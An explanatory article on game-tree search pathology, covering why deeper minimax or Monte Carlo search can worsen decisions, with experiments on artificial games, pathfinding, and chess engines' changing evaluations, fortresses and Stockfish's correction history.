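The last column is the chance that the program picks the right move when exactly one of its two moves wins. The program searches the position after each move to the given depth and chooses at random if both get the same value, so the chance is 1 − (p + q)/2.

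Lost positions are the easiest to misjudge, because a single mistake is enough to make one look won. When p and q are small, the formulas reduce to p′ ≈ 2q and q′ ≈ 0.764p. Small errors therefore grow by a factor of about 1.53 every two plies, or about 24% per ply.

If the search goes deep enough, almost every position ends up with the same label. The fraction of positions that look lost follows the same rule as the fraction that are lost, but errors change its starting value. With 10% errors it starts at 40.6% instead of 38.2%, and each ply of search moves it further from 38.2%, to 35.3% after one ply, 41.8% after two and 33.9% after three. After sixteen plies 93% of positions look lost, and the program is mostly choosing moves at random.

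*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) proved a more general version. The theorem requires the evaluation function to return its highest possible value with at least some minimum probability at every position. This probability may depend only to a limited extent on the values of other positions at the same depth. If these conditions hold and the game has enough moves per position, the chance that all moves receive the same backed-up value approaches 1 as the search deepens.

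### Board-splitting games

The computer scientist Judea Pearl invented a game that comes close to these assumptions. It starts with a board of squares, each randomly set to 1 or −1. The first player cuts the board vertically into equal strips and keeps one. The opponent cuts that strip horizontally into equal parts and keeps one, and they continue in turn until a single square is left. The player who moved last wins if that square is 1 and loses if it is −1. Nau called this a P-game. He evaluated positions by the share of remaining squares that favour a given player, which is a sensible guide and becomes more accurate as the board shrinks.

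Nau also designed a variant, the N-game, in which nearby positions resemble each other. The moves are the same, but he gave every branch of the game tree a random value of 1 or −1 and set each square according to the sum of the values along the path to it. Two squares whose paths separate only near the end share most of the values in their sums.

He generated 3,200 games of each kind and size, and measured how often minimax chose correctly between a winning move and a losing one. With seven plies left to play, the results were:

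| Search depth | P-game, 2 moves per position | P-game, 5 moves | N-game, 5 moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76.2% | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 53.8% | 99.8% |

With five moves per position, each extra ply of search brings the P-game program's score closer to the 50% that guessing would get, but a six-ply search makes no mistakes. With two moves per position, deeper search does not make decisions worse in a game this short, but Nau's calculations show that it does in longer games.

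### Similar neighbours

In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau, Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams all attributed the benefit of deeper search in real games to the similarity between nearby positions. A chess move usually changes little on the board, so a strong position tends to have strong neighbours. Nau's two games support this, since they differ only in how he filled the board.

The formulas above show why similarity would help. In the extreme case, both moves from a position are always equally good. Every won position then has two winning moves and looks lost only if the evaluation function misjudges both resulting positions, so q′ = p². Lost positions are as easy to misjudge as before. If p and q both start at 10%, they become 19% and 1% after one ply, and 2.0% and 3.6% after two, so searching two plies removes most of the error in this case.

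Real games lie in between. If a is the share of won positions with two winning moves, small errors change by a factor of 2(1 − a) every two plies. They grow if a is below one half and shrink if it is above. In the independent model, a was only 23.6%.

Pearl was not convinced that this explained chess. According to *Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009), he accepted that dependence between neighbours removes the pathology but objected that real games have too little of it.

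### Early wins and losses

Pearl's own explanation was that real games can end early. A program knows the exact value of a checkmate, and a deeper search finds more of them. He called such positions traps. According to Nau, Pearl had calculated that in one class of games the evaluation error would have to fall by more than half with each extra ply to prevent pathology, but that the pathology disappeared when he added early endings at random. (The two-move model above is less demanding. An error that fell by about a third every two plies would offset the growth.)

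Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, reports a 1980s test of this idea on board splitting. A board-splitting game never ends early, so he changed the evaluation function instead. His improved function gave the highest possible score to any board with a row of only 1s, because the player who cuts horizontally can always keep that row and win. It gave the same score to boards with a full diagonal of 1s, and the lowest score to boards with a column that was a forced win for the opponent. It scored all other boards by counting their 1s.

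For each board size, he generated 100 games and increased one player's search depth while the opponent looked only at the next moves. Wherever deeper search gave worse results with the plain count, it did not do so with the improved function. The improved function also helped in small games where the plain count was not pathological. In one set of twelve-ply games, a player searching ten plies ahead won 66 of 100 with the plain count and 90 with the improved function.

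Full rows are much more common on small boards. If each square is a 1 with probability 38.2%, the fair value for two moves per position, a random 8×8 board has a full row of 1s about 0.4% of the time, a 4×4 board 8% of the time and a 2×2 board 27% of the time. A deeper search therefore reaches many more positions that the improved function scores exactly. This fits Pearl's explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the new function is also more accurate overall. With 100 games per setting, the win rates are uncertain by up to about ten percentage points either way.

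### Errors on a finer scale

Mitja Luštrek, Gams and Bratko argued in 2005 that a model can avoid the pathology without traps or similar neighbours. *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek's summary of his doctoral thesis, describes how they replaced the wins and losses in Beal's model with real numbers. The evaluation function returns a position's true value plus normally distributed noise of equal size at every depth. In this model, deeper search does not make decisions worse.

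This is because each move changes a position's value by a limited amount. Positions just below a balanced root are therefore nearly balanced too, and a little noise can make a narrow win look like a loss. Many positions further down are clearly won or clearly lost. With a noise of 1, a position with a true value of 0.5 looks lost 31% of the time, compared with 2% for a position with a true value of 2. Beal had assumed that wins are misjudged as losses equally often at every depth, which underestimates how reliable the evaluations of deeper leaves are.

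Luštrek also explains why minimax reduces noise in this model. When the better of two moves is underestimated, the estimate for the other move may be higher and partly make up for the error. If two moves are equally good and the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate has a standard deviation of 0.83. The optimizer's curse makes the higher estimate too high on average, but by about the same amount for every move the program compares, so the choice hardly changes. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) cites an example from real chess. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko found that in the endgame of king and rook against king, backed-up values could become less accurate with depth while the choice of moves improved.

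The real-valued model does become pathological if the evaluation function can return only a few different values. Minimax keeps one value from each group of siblings and tends to discard the extremes, so after a few levels only two values may be left, as in Beal's model. This happens sooner when each position has more moves. Wilson and colleagues note that most chess programs have evaluation functions with thousands of possible values.

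### Chess endgames, kalah and the 8-puzzle

By 2010 there were several partial explanations. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) varied three factors in the same set of simulated games. It measured pathology by dividing the share of correct decisions at one depth by the share one ply deeper, so a ratio above 1 means that the extra ply made decisions worse. According to Zuckerman and colleagues' summary, pathology was more common and more severe with more moves per position, fewer possible evaluations and less similarity between neighbouring positions.

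Nau and colleagues then looked for this effect in real games. In two chess endgames, where databases give the true value of every position, deeper search led to worse decisions in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions, although it helped overall. In the 8-puzzle, a one-player game of sliding eight numbered tiles around a 3×3 grid, the figure was 19.7%.

The problem was worse in Kalah, an African board game in which two players move seeds from pit to pit and try to collect the most. With enough moves per position, deeper search gave worse decisions throughout the game, which no one had seen in a real game before. However, the researchers simplified the rules, so their version is a different game from the one people play. They ended each game after a fixed number of moves, left out the usual bonus turn, and kept the number of choices constant by letting a player "move" from an empty pit, which does nothing.

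### Pathfinding

Computer game characters often have to find their way across a map in very little time. The game company BioWare, for example, limited planning to 1–3 milliseconds for all moving characters together. Programs therefore look only a few steps ahead and estimate the remaining distance. In an earlier paper, *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding*, Luštrek and Vadim Bulitko had pointed out that pathology is a practical problem in pathfinding, whereas minimax pathology appears only in theory.

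Luštrek and Bulitko measured the size of the problem in *Thinking Too Much*. They took five maps from a commercial role-playing game, with between 2,765 and 16,142 squares that a character could enter, and generated 1,000 problems in which the shortest route had a length of 90 to 100. Their program looks d moves ahead. For each square at the edge of its search, it adds the distance to that square to the estimated distance from there to the goal. It then walks all the way to the best edge square before searching again. The initial estimate assumes no obstacles. If a search shows that the estimate for its starting square was too low, the program raises that estimate, which eventually gets the character out of dead ends.

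They ran each problem with every lookahead from 1 to 10. In 92.8% of the problems, at least one of the nine one-step increases in lookahead made the route longer. But on average only about 2.4 of the nine did, so searching one step deeper usually shortened the route or left it unchanged.

The maps themselves were not the main cause. An extra step of lookahead turned a correct first move into a wrong one on only 3.9% of squares. Problems look worse than single squares because each problem combines many decisions. Luštrek and Bulitko therefore also averaged the share of wrong moves over 485 random squares per problem, about as many as the program visits. By this measure, 16.9% of the problems were pathological, compared with 93.7% when the program walked the route.

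Most of the difference came from how many moves the program made after each search. With a lookahead of ten, it searched only once every ten moves, which offset much of the benefit of the deeper search. When Luštrek and Bulitko made it search after every move, the figure fell from 93.7% to 34.7%, and routes became 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter for lookaheads above 1. However, the program then examined about ten times as many squares per move at the greatest depth.

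Learning also contributed, because a program with a short lookahead revisits the same squares more often and so benefits more from its corrected estimates. When each move was judged without these corrections, the figure was 70.4%.

They also suspected that the pathology arose partly because the distance estimate is optimistic, meaning that it never exceeds the true distance. Because of the optimizer's curse, a program that compares more edge squares is more likely to pick one with a badly underestimated distance. They tried an estimate that was too high by as much as the original was too low. The routes became 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter and nearly optimal, but 86.1% of the problems were still pathological. The share in which at least four of the nine extra steps of search lengthened the route rose from 18% to 55%. Many of these increases in route length were probably tiny, because the routes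 were so close to the shortest possible. No real program could use this estimate, because calculating it requires the true distance.

### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search averages the values below a move, so the error formulas for minimax do not apply to it. Earlier research had shown that it can overlook a short winning reply, called a shallow trap, however long it runs. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) studied whether its decisions can start out good and then get worse as it runs longer. They used UCT, the standard version, which selects moves with the UCB1 formula.

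Critical win-loss games are a family of artificial games in which every position is either won or lost. The program generates the game tree from the top down, so it never has to store the whole game. If the side to move is losing, all its moves lose. If it is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with probability γ, called the critical rate. Every move from a winning position therefore keeps the win when γ = 0, and only one does when γ = 1.

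Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games of at most 50 plies for each combination of settings. Their main experiment used critical rates of 0.9 and 1, three numbers of moves per position, two evaluation functions and five values of the exploration constant C. To evaluate a won position, the program drew a random score from those that the chess engine Stockfish gives to won chess positions. For a lost position, it drew from the scores for lost ones. UCT then ran for between 10 and 100,000 rounds. The pathology index is the share of correct decisions after a given number of rounds divided by the share after 10. If UCT were right in 80% of games after 10 rounds and in 60% after 10,000, the index would be 0.75.

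At γ = 1 the index fell below 1 at every setting, and also in games of 200 and 2,000 plies. At γ = 0.9 the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a high exploration constant. At γ = 0.5 it was almost absent.

They also proved that for γ = 1 UCT becomes pathological even if every evaluation is correct, provided that

$$C \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}}$$

where N is the number of rounds. This condition is extreme. The usual value of C is about 1.4, but the theorem requires at least 330 for 100 rounds and about 233,000 for 10,000 rounds. With such a constant the program ignores its results and visits all branches equally. In the experiments, pathology often appeared at much lower values.

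For example, suppose each position has two moves and γ = 1. One ply below the winning move, 100% of positions are won for the program, compared with 50% below the losing move. Three plies below, the figures are 75% and 62.5%, and five plies below, 68.8% and 65.6%. The gap halves with each ply, and most positions in an evenly grown tree lie in its deepest layers, so the averages for the two moves become almost equal as the tree deepens. The leaf evaluations are all correct, and minimax would use them to choose the winning move. Averaging hides the difference between the moves because it includes play that no sensible player would choose.

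Deeper minimax search also gave worse decisions in these games when it used the imperfect Stockfish-based scores, mostly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. This roughly agrees with the error formulas. In a game with two moves per position, γ is the share of won positions that have only one winning move, so small errors start to grow at γ = 0.5. The same calculation for five moves gives about 0.67. The Stockfish-based scores can take many different values and pathology still occurred, so a finely graded evaluation function does not always prevent it.

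Whether UCT behaves this way in any real game is an open question. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess by comparing 20-ply Stockfish searches of each position with searches of the positions after every possible move. The rate was above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of positions. But they treated any advantage as a win and ignored draws. In a balanced position, a harmless move that changes the score from slightly positive to slightly negative would count as a losing mistake, so the true rates are probably lower. UCT showed little or no pathology in Pearl's board-splitting games, though they could test these only at small sizes. Nguyen and Ramanujan advise UCT users to plot its accuracy against the number of rounds before relying on longer searches.

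### Other ways of backing up values

The trouble may come from treating estimates as exact. Pearl suggested that the evaluation function should instead return the probability that a position is won, and that the program should combine these probabilities up the tree. On the first player's turn, the probability that at least one move wins is 1 − ∏(1 − vᵢ), where vᵢ is the first player's chance of winning after move i. On the opponent's turn, every reply has to leave the first player winning, which has probability ∏vᵢ. This method, called the product rule, assumes that the probabilities are independent.

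The product rule can choose a different move from minimax. Suppose the opponent has two replies to each of two moves. After the first move, both replies leave the first player with a 0.7 chance of winning, and after the second move they leave 0.6 and 0.95. Minimax scores the moves at 0.7 and 0.6 and plays the first. The product rule scores them at 0.49 and 0.57 and plays the second, because the first gives the opponent two replies that each have a fairly good chance of winning.

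Nau compared minimax with the product rule on P-games with two moves per position and ten plies left to play. As the search depth rose from one ply to six and then eight, minimax's rate of correct decisions fell from 67.5% to 65.0% and then 58.1%, while the product rule's rose from 67.0% to 68.4% and then 74.7%. On N-games, where the probabilities are far from independent, the two rules were within about 1.3% of each other.

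Better decisions led to surprisingly few extra wins. Nau had the two rules play each other 3,200 times at each search depth, and the product rule won between 47.8% and 54.0% of the games. With a better estimate of the probabilities, its best result was 54.9%. The two rules were about equally accurate in most positions during a game. A player who gained an advantage from an opponent's mistake also had to keep playing well to hold it, and at these error rates the player often lost it again.

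Even the product rule became pathological on P-games when Wilson and colleagues gave it an artificial evaluation function that was wrong 10% of the time at every depth. Their alternative, error-minimizing minimax, stores an estimated error with every value. At each position, the program compares the backed-up value with a direct evaluation. If the two values disagree, it keeps the one with the smaller estimated error. If they agree, it keeps that value and the smaller of the two error estimates.

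In one example, the program searches two plies ahead, and each evaluation has a 10% chance of error. After one move, both of the opponent's replies look won for the program. The search result is wrong if either evaluation is wrong, a 19% chance, so the program instead uses its direct evaluation of the position after that move, which has a 10% chance of error. After the other move, one reply looks won and the other lost. The search wrongly scores this position as lost with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, so the program keeps the search result. The root looks won, which is wrong only if the first move actually loses and the second was scored correctly, a probability of 0.10 × 0.91 = 9.1%. Without the direct evaluation, the probability of error at the root would have been 17.3%.

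The method was the only one of the three that did not get worse with depth in that test on P-games. With Nau's count of winning squares, the product rule was slightly better. Zuckerman and colleagues later ran 5,000 P-games with evaluations that were wrong 20% of the time. At a depth of seven plies, error-minimizing minimax made over 20% more correct decisions than ordinary minimax. They also mixed the two kinds of board by resetting a share of the squares in an N-game at random. With the count of winning squares, their method had an advantage only when about half or more of the squares were reset. In the simplified version of kalah, it beat minimax at every depth they tried.

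These comparisons gave both methods the same search depth, which favours error-minimizing minimax. It has to visit every position to calculate the errors, so it can't use alpha-beta pruning. In the same computing time, ordinary minimax with pruning could search up to about twice as deep. Error-minimizing minimax also assumes that errors at neighbouring positions are independent, which they seldom are, and it requires an estimate of how often the evaluation function is wrong. For kalah, Zuckerman and colleagues set this rate at 20% by trial and error.

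## Chess engines that change their evaluation as they search deeper

Researchers can count a program's errors in an artificial game tree because they know which positions are won. Nobody knows the true value of most chess positions, so researchers often measure how much an engine's results change from one depth to the next. If two depths give different best moves, one of the searches may be wrong, or the two moves may be equally good. If both depths give the same move, that doesn't show the move is correct, because both searches can contain the same mistake.

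### One result for every depth

Nearly all chess engines use iterative deepening. The engine searches the position to a depth of one ply, then starts again and searches to two plies, then three, and so on until time runs out. Each iteration produces a best move and an evaluation, so the engine always has a move ready.

Repeating the shallower searches adds little time. With 35 moves per position and perfect alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six on average, so all the earlier iterations together take about 1/6 + 1/36 + … = 20% as long as the last one. They often save more time than that, because their results help the engine examine the best move first, which makes pruning more effective.

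The depth of an iteration is only nominal. Heinz (2000) points out in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* that programs keep their extensions and pruning switched on when they search to a "fixed depth". A 12-ply search therefore follows some lines much further than 12 plies and drops others earlier.

### How often the best move changes

In 1985 the computer-chess researcher M. M. Newborn recorded the best moves that Belle chose at each depth up to 11 plies in 447 positions. He proposed that the rating gained from an extra ply is proportional to how often that ply changes the best move:

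$$RI(d+1) = \frac{BC(d+1)}{BC(d)}\,RI(d)$$

Here RI(d) is the rating improvement from searching d plies instead of d − 1, and BC(d) is the share of positions in which the best move changes at depth d. If the sixth ply changes the best move in 25% of positions and adds 150 rating points, and the seventh changes it in 20%, the seventh should add 120 points.

In 1997 Hyatt and Newborn had Crafty, Hyatt's chess program, search 347 positions to 14 plies. Ernst Heinz repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought. He removed duplicate positions, which left 343, and recalculated Crafty's results for those. Heinz (1999) reports that both programs still found a new best move in about 16% of searches at depths of 11 to 14 plies. The rate had fallen from more than a third at three plies, but neither program's results were conclusive evidence that it would keep falling. With 343 positions,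 a rate of 16% is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a slow decline.

Heinz objected to treating every change of best move as an improvement, because a program can switch back and forth between two good moves without playing any better. He therefore also counted fresh best moves, which no earlier iteration had ranked first. At most depths they made up 30% to 50% of all changes. Adding up the counts in Heinz's *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions* (1999) and its companion pages on the *Middlegame Positions* and the *Remaining Positions* gives 83 fresh best moves for DarkThought and 91 for Crafty, in 1,372 searches per program at 11 to 14 plies. So in about 6% to 7% of positions, an extra ply at these depths produced a move that the program had never ranked first before.

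The chess programmer Ed Schröder had his program Rebel count how often its best move changed as it searched deeper in test games against itself. In *The law of diminishing returns* (2002), he writes that the rate is below 2% from 16 plies on, although his table gives 2.9% at 16 plies and 1.6% at 17. Heinz had found a much higher rate, roughly 15%, when DarkThought searched to 16 plies.

| Depth | Crafty | DarkThought | Rebel | Searches by Rebel |
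| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 30.6% | 31.8% | 28.8% | 113,194 |
| 6 | 27.4% | 24.5% | 26.2% | 108,633 |
| 8 | 22.4% | 25.1% | 21.8% | 102,782 |
| 10 | 17.2% | 24.2% | 15.5% | 59,032 |
| 12 | 16.9% | 15.5% | 10.0% | 23,496 |
| 14 | 15.5% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 6,911 |

The results may differ because of which searches reached the deeper iterations (last column). Crafty and DarkThought searched every position to the full depth, but Rebel played with a clock, so only its faster searches got that far. The three programs roughly agree up to eight plies, where Rebel's sample still contains 90% of its searches. Rebel's rate falls well below the others only after most of its searches have stopped. The 6% that reached 14 plies probably include many simple endgames and positions with only one sensible move.

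Engines change their best move less often when White is well ahead. Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, had several engines search more than 40,000 positions from world championship matches. At 12 plies, Crafty changed its best move in 23.2% of positions where White was ahead by less than a pawn, but in only 17.9% of those where White was ahead by two pawns or more. For Rybka, a stronger engine, the corresponding rates were 19.0% and 12.2%. In balanced positions, Crafty changed its best move less often after move 50 than earlier in the game.

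These differences are too small to explain a fall to 2.9%, so Rebel's sample must have been unusual in other ways, or Rebel itself was more stable. One possible reason is that a program in the middle of a game still has stored results from its previous move, while a program given an isolated test position has none. The rate probably keeps falling, but more slowly than in Rebel's figures. Guid cites a 2005 study by Renze Steenhuisen in which Crafty searched 4,500 opening positions to 18 plies and the rate declined exponentially, at a speed that depended on the test set.

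Guid also compared four engines on the same positions, and the stronger ones changed their best move less often. But he warns against treating stability as accuracy, since an engine that always picked the first legal move in alphabetical order would never change its choice.

Rebel's evaluations settled less than its choice of move as it searched deeper. Schröder also counted how often the evaluation changed by at least half a pawn from one iteration to the next. The rate fell to 3.1% at nine plies and then rose to 5.1% at 16, where such jumps were more common than changes of best move. He cautioned that the count includes positions with one side already a rook or queen ahead, where evaluations fluctuate a lot without affecting the result.

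### The swing between odd and even depths

Sometimes an engine prefers one move at odd depths and another at even depths. Heinz's *Experimental Results* (1999) includes these switches in a broader category of changes, those that return to the best move from two iterations earlier. This category made up about a quarter of all changes at 11 to 14 plies. Heinz explains that such changes typically occur when several good moves have nearly equal scores.

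The evaluation swings between odd and even depths because the side that makes the last move in the search has an advantage. Most useful quiet moves, such as bringing out a piece, raise the evaluation for the side that plays them. If White is to move, White makes the last move in a search of odd depth, and Black's reply lies beyond the horizon. In a search of even depth, Black makes the last move. Quiescence search doesn't correct this, because it leaves out quiet moves.

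Suppose White has two candidate moves. Move A leads to an open position, in which each further move is worth 0.3 pawns to the side that plays it. Move B leads to a quieter one, in which each is worth 0.1. Immediately after the move, the engine evaluates A at 0.3 and B at 0.2. At odd depths, both sides make the same number of further moves, so the gains cancel out and A is better. At even depths, Black makes one more of these moves than White, which lowers A to 0 and B to 0.1, so B is better. The engine therefore changes its preferred move each time it searches one move deeper, and its reported evaluation alternates between 0.3 and 0.1.

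If an extra ply changed every move's score by the same amount, the evaluation would swing but the best move would stay the same. The swing therefore affects the choice of move mainly when the candidates have similar scores and lead to different kinds of position.

Heinz's counts fit this explanation. In each of his opening and middlegame sets, of 106 and 107 positions, the preferred move switched back to that of two iterations earlier in about six to eight positions per iteration from nine plies on. This happened in only three or four of the 130 later positions, which were mostly endgames. With fewer pieces on the board, there is usually less to gain from one more developing move. Crafty's rate of changes in the opening also stayed near 20% at depths where DarkThought's had fallen below that. Heinz thought this was probably because Crafty's evaluation gave more weight to development and to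 tempo, the value of an extra move.

### Diminishing returns in self-play

A more direct way to measure the benefit of an extra ply is to play two copies of a program against each other at different search depths. Ken Thompson tried this with Belle in 1982 and found that each extra ply added about 246 rating points, with no sign that the gain shrank up to eight plies. Later experiments with other programs found gains of around 200 points per ply. Heinz argued that most of these matches were far too short to show whether the gain was shrinking. Thompson's matches had 20 games each, and if a program scores 75% in 20 games, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 19 percentage points.

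Heinz estimated that a match would need at least 1,000 games. He had two copies of Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, play 14,650 games against each other in seven matches. In each match, one copy searched one ply deeper than the other.

| Depths | Games | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Deeper copy lost | Rating difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
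| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

This was the first self-play experiment to show diminishing returns in chess with 95% statistical confidence. As the search depths increased, the deeper copy won less often and drew more often, but it didn't lose more often. This was probably because both copies were making fewer mistakes that the other could exploit.

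The decline is roughly consistent with Newborn's hypothesis. Between six and twelve plies, Fritz's gain per ply fell by 47%, while the rate of best-move changes fell by 38% for Crafty and 37% for DarkThought. The comparison is only a rough check because the gains and the best-move changes come from different programs.

A self-play match in which one copy of an engine searches one ply deeper than the other measures only the evaluation errors that the extra ply can correct. Both copies use the same evaluation function, so if it misjudges a kind of position at every depth, the deeper copy gains no advantage and neither copy exploits the mistake.

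### Evaluations that should rise with depth

An evaluation can change with depth for reasons other than error. In a won position it should rise, because a deeper search gets closer to winning more material or giving checkmate. Guid found that in the world championship positions where White was ahead by at least two pawns, Crafty's average evaluation rose from 2.64 at three plies to 3.68 at twelve, and Rybka's from 2.49 to 3.75. Where White was ahead by less than a pawn, the averages barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.39 for Crafty and from 0.31 to 0.30 for Rybka.

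Guid's method exaggerates the rise somewhat, because he grouped the positions by their 12-ply evaluation. Positions whose evaluations happened to rise in the last few plies of search were therefore more likely to end up in the group above two pawns than those whose evaluations happened to fall.

However, this behavior is useful, because an engine that gave every won position the same value would have no way to choose the moves that make progress. Rybka 2.1c, a version of the highest-rated program of 2006, had this problem in the endgame of king and rook against king. At search depths of four plies or more, it gave every winning position a value of 4.92. Guid had it play from 100 positions in which perfect play gives mate in 16 moves, against a defender that always chose the best reply. When it searched ten plies, it failed to win 19 of the games within the 50 moves that the rules allow. When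 it searched only two plies, it still gave winning positions different values, and it won every game.

This is an unusual case of deeper search making play worse. Rybka correctly evaluated the position as won at every depth, but the deeper search removed the differences in value that had guided it towards mate, and ten plies were not enough to find a mate 16 moves away. Later versions did not have this problem.

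### Fortresses

A fortress is a position in which one side has much more material but can't break through if the other side defends correctly. Engines often evaluate it as an easy win. Searching deeper may not help, since the attacker can shuffle pieces indefinitely and keep the extra material at every leaf of the search tree.

Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, proposed detecting fortresses by how the evaluation changes with search depth. In a won position, the evaluation should improve as the engine searches deeper. If it stays almost the same at every depth, and several moves get the same value, the stronger side may have no way to make progress.

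One of their examples comes from an endgame manual by the chess trainer Mark Dvoretsky. White can capture Black's queen with 1.Nxb6, the move every leading engine of the time chose. Black recaptures with 1...cxb6, and after 2.h4 gxh4 3.Qd2 h3 4.gxh3 h4, White has a queen against a bishop but can't break through. From there, Rybka put White's advantage at between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 plies, which would normally be enough to win. That range is only 0.06 pawns, whereas Rybka's average evaluation in Guid's won positions rose by 1.26 pawns between three and twelve plies.

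White should play 1.Qd2, which prepares to win the pawn on a5, instead of taking the queen on b6. In the plan Guid and Bratko give, White makes seven quiet moves with the queen, king and knight, then takes the pawn on the 15th ply. Capturing on b6 wins a queen for a knight at once, so an engine that compares only the evaluations will choose the capture.

They tested the idea on 12 of Dvoretsky's fortresses, using Rybka and another strong engine, Houdini. In all 12, both engines' evaluations became practically constant beyond a certain depth. This shows that fortresses tend to have flat curves, but the test included no won positions for comparison, so it doesn't show how often those have flat curves too.

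Two of the paper's examples are false alarms. In the rook endgame, Rybka's evaluation stayed at 4.92 although the position was an easy win. In another Dvoretsky position, the evaluations of the highest-ranked moves were almost constant up to 20 plies, but White can win with 1.g4, which gives up two of the three remaining white pawns. With its normal settings, Rybka did not recommend this move even at 30 plies. A flat evaluation therefore shows only that the engine has found no way to make progress.

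For such cases, Guid and Bratko suggested a second step: having the engine calculate an exact value for every legal move. A normal search doesn't do this, because alpha-beta pruning abandons a move as soon as it proves to be worse than the best one so far. When Rybka calculated all the values, the evaluation of 1.g4 started low but kept rising, and the move became Rybka's first choice at 17 plies. The rise was already visible between 2 and 10 plies. Reaching 12 plies for all moves took less than ten seconds on their computer, but they did not claim that an engine would have time for this in every tournament game. They recommended the method mainly for correspondence chess, where a human has days to guide the engine.

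Guid and Bratko (2017) revisited the subject in *Influence of Search Depth on Position Evaluation*, using Stockfish 8 and a large set of positions from real games. They again found that evaluations tended to increase with depth in won positions and decrease in lost ones. They argued that engines change their best move less often in won positions because the evaluations of the best moves rise faster with depth than those of other moves, widening the gaps between them.

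Their test problems also show the defender's side. In one, White sacrifices a bishop with 1.Ba4+, drives the black king back with four pawn checks and lets it take a second piece on d8. White then closes the position with 6.f5, which secures a draw. An engine that can't recognise the fortress at the end will count only the lost pieces and search for another move.

### Comparing results from unequal depths

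If evaluations of won positions rise with depth, an engine shouldn't compare a deep result directly with a shallow one. Guid illustrates this with a position from the 1954 world championship match between Mikhail Botvinnik and Vasily Smyslov. White could advance a pawn with 40.a6 or attack a bishop with 40.Ne6. Both moves probably win, but the knight move lets Black take the a-pawn and gives better chances of a draw. Crafty's evaluations were:

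| Depth | 40.a6 | 40.Ne6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2.47 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.46 |
| 12 | 3.46 | 2.84 |
| 14 | 3.84 | 3.17 |
| 16 | 4.45 | 3.59 |

At equal depths, Crafty always scores the pawn move higher than the knight move. But if it had searched the pawn move to 10 plies and the knight move to 12, it would have scored them 2.72 and 2.84 respectively and chosen the knight move. Botvinnik played 40.a6 and won five moves later.

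Unequal depths are common, both because of extensions and because engines reuse stored results. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, so engines keep a transposition table, which records the result for each position and the depth of the search behind it. Suppose an engine needs to search a position four plies deep and the table has an eight-ply result from another line. The engine uses the stored result, which saves time and is usually more accurate than a new four-ply search. But it may then compare that result with one for a neighbouring position searched only four plies deep.

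The table can also cause an engine to get conflicting results for the same move. To save time, engines first run a quick search that only tests whether a move is better than the best one so far. If the move passes, they search it again for its exact value. The quick search may have used a deep stored result that the engine has since overwritten, in which case the second search uses shallower results and may rate the move as worse. For similar reasons, two searches of one position to the same nominal depth can return different values, depending on what was in the table when each began.

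Guid concluded that researchers who average many evaluations should search every move to the same fixed depth, as he did when he used Crafty to compare the play of world champions. A playing engine can't easily follow this advice, because much of its strength comes from extending some lines and reusing stored results.

### Correction history

Current versions of Stockfish record how far search results differ from the direct, or static, evaluation in positions with a given arrangement of pawns. When the engine next evaluates a position with the same arrangement, it adjusts the static evaluation to reduce that difference. In the forum post *@Discord guys*, Viz (2024), who programmed Stockfish's version, credits the idea to the developer of another engine, Caissa.

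The original rules appear in the change description reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history*, a page on a site that tests new versions of Stockfish. Let e be the static evaluation, v the search result, d the search depth and C the table entry for the pawn structure. Stockfish first calculates an update

$$u = f(d)\,(v-e)$$

where f increases linearly with depth, so that deeper searches count for more. It limits u to the range from −512 to 512 and then applies the formula that it also uses for its other history tables:

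$$C \leftarrow C + u - \frac{C\,|u|}{1024}$$

The corrected evaluation is e + C/32. Since C is limited to ±1,024, the correction is at most 32 of the engine's internal units, a small fraction of a pawn.

For example, suppose the entry starts at 0 and three searches in a row find that positions with this pawn structure are worse than they look, each giving an update of −256. The entry goes to −256, −448 and then −592, and the correction goes to −8, −14 and then −18.5 units. Each step is smaller than the last because the final term pulls the entry back towards 0, which also lets newer results gradually replace older ones.

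Stockfish doesn't record a position if a capture there scored high enough to end the search of that position. Knowing that a capture wins a piece helps evaluate that position but does little to help evaluate others with the same pawns. The method can reduce only errors that positions with the same pawns have in common.

It is also unlikely to help with fortresses. In Dvoretsky's queen-against-bishop position, searches of every depth gave almost the same evaluation, so the static evaluation was probably close to it too. The difference v − e would then be near 0, and the table would record almost no error. Even the largest correction would be far too small to reduce an evaluation of 6.8 pawns to a draw.

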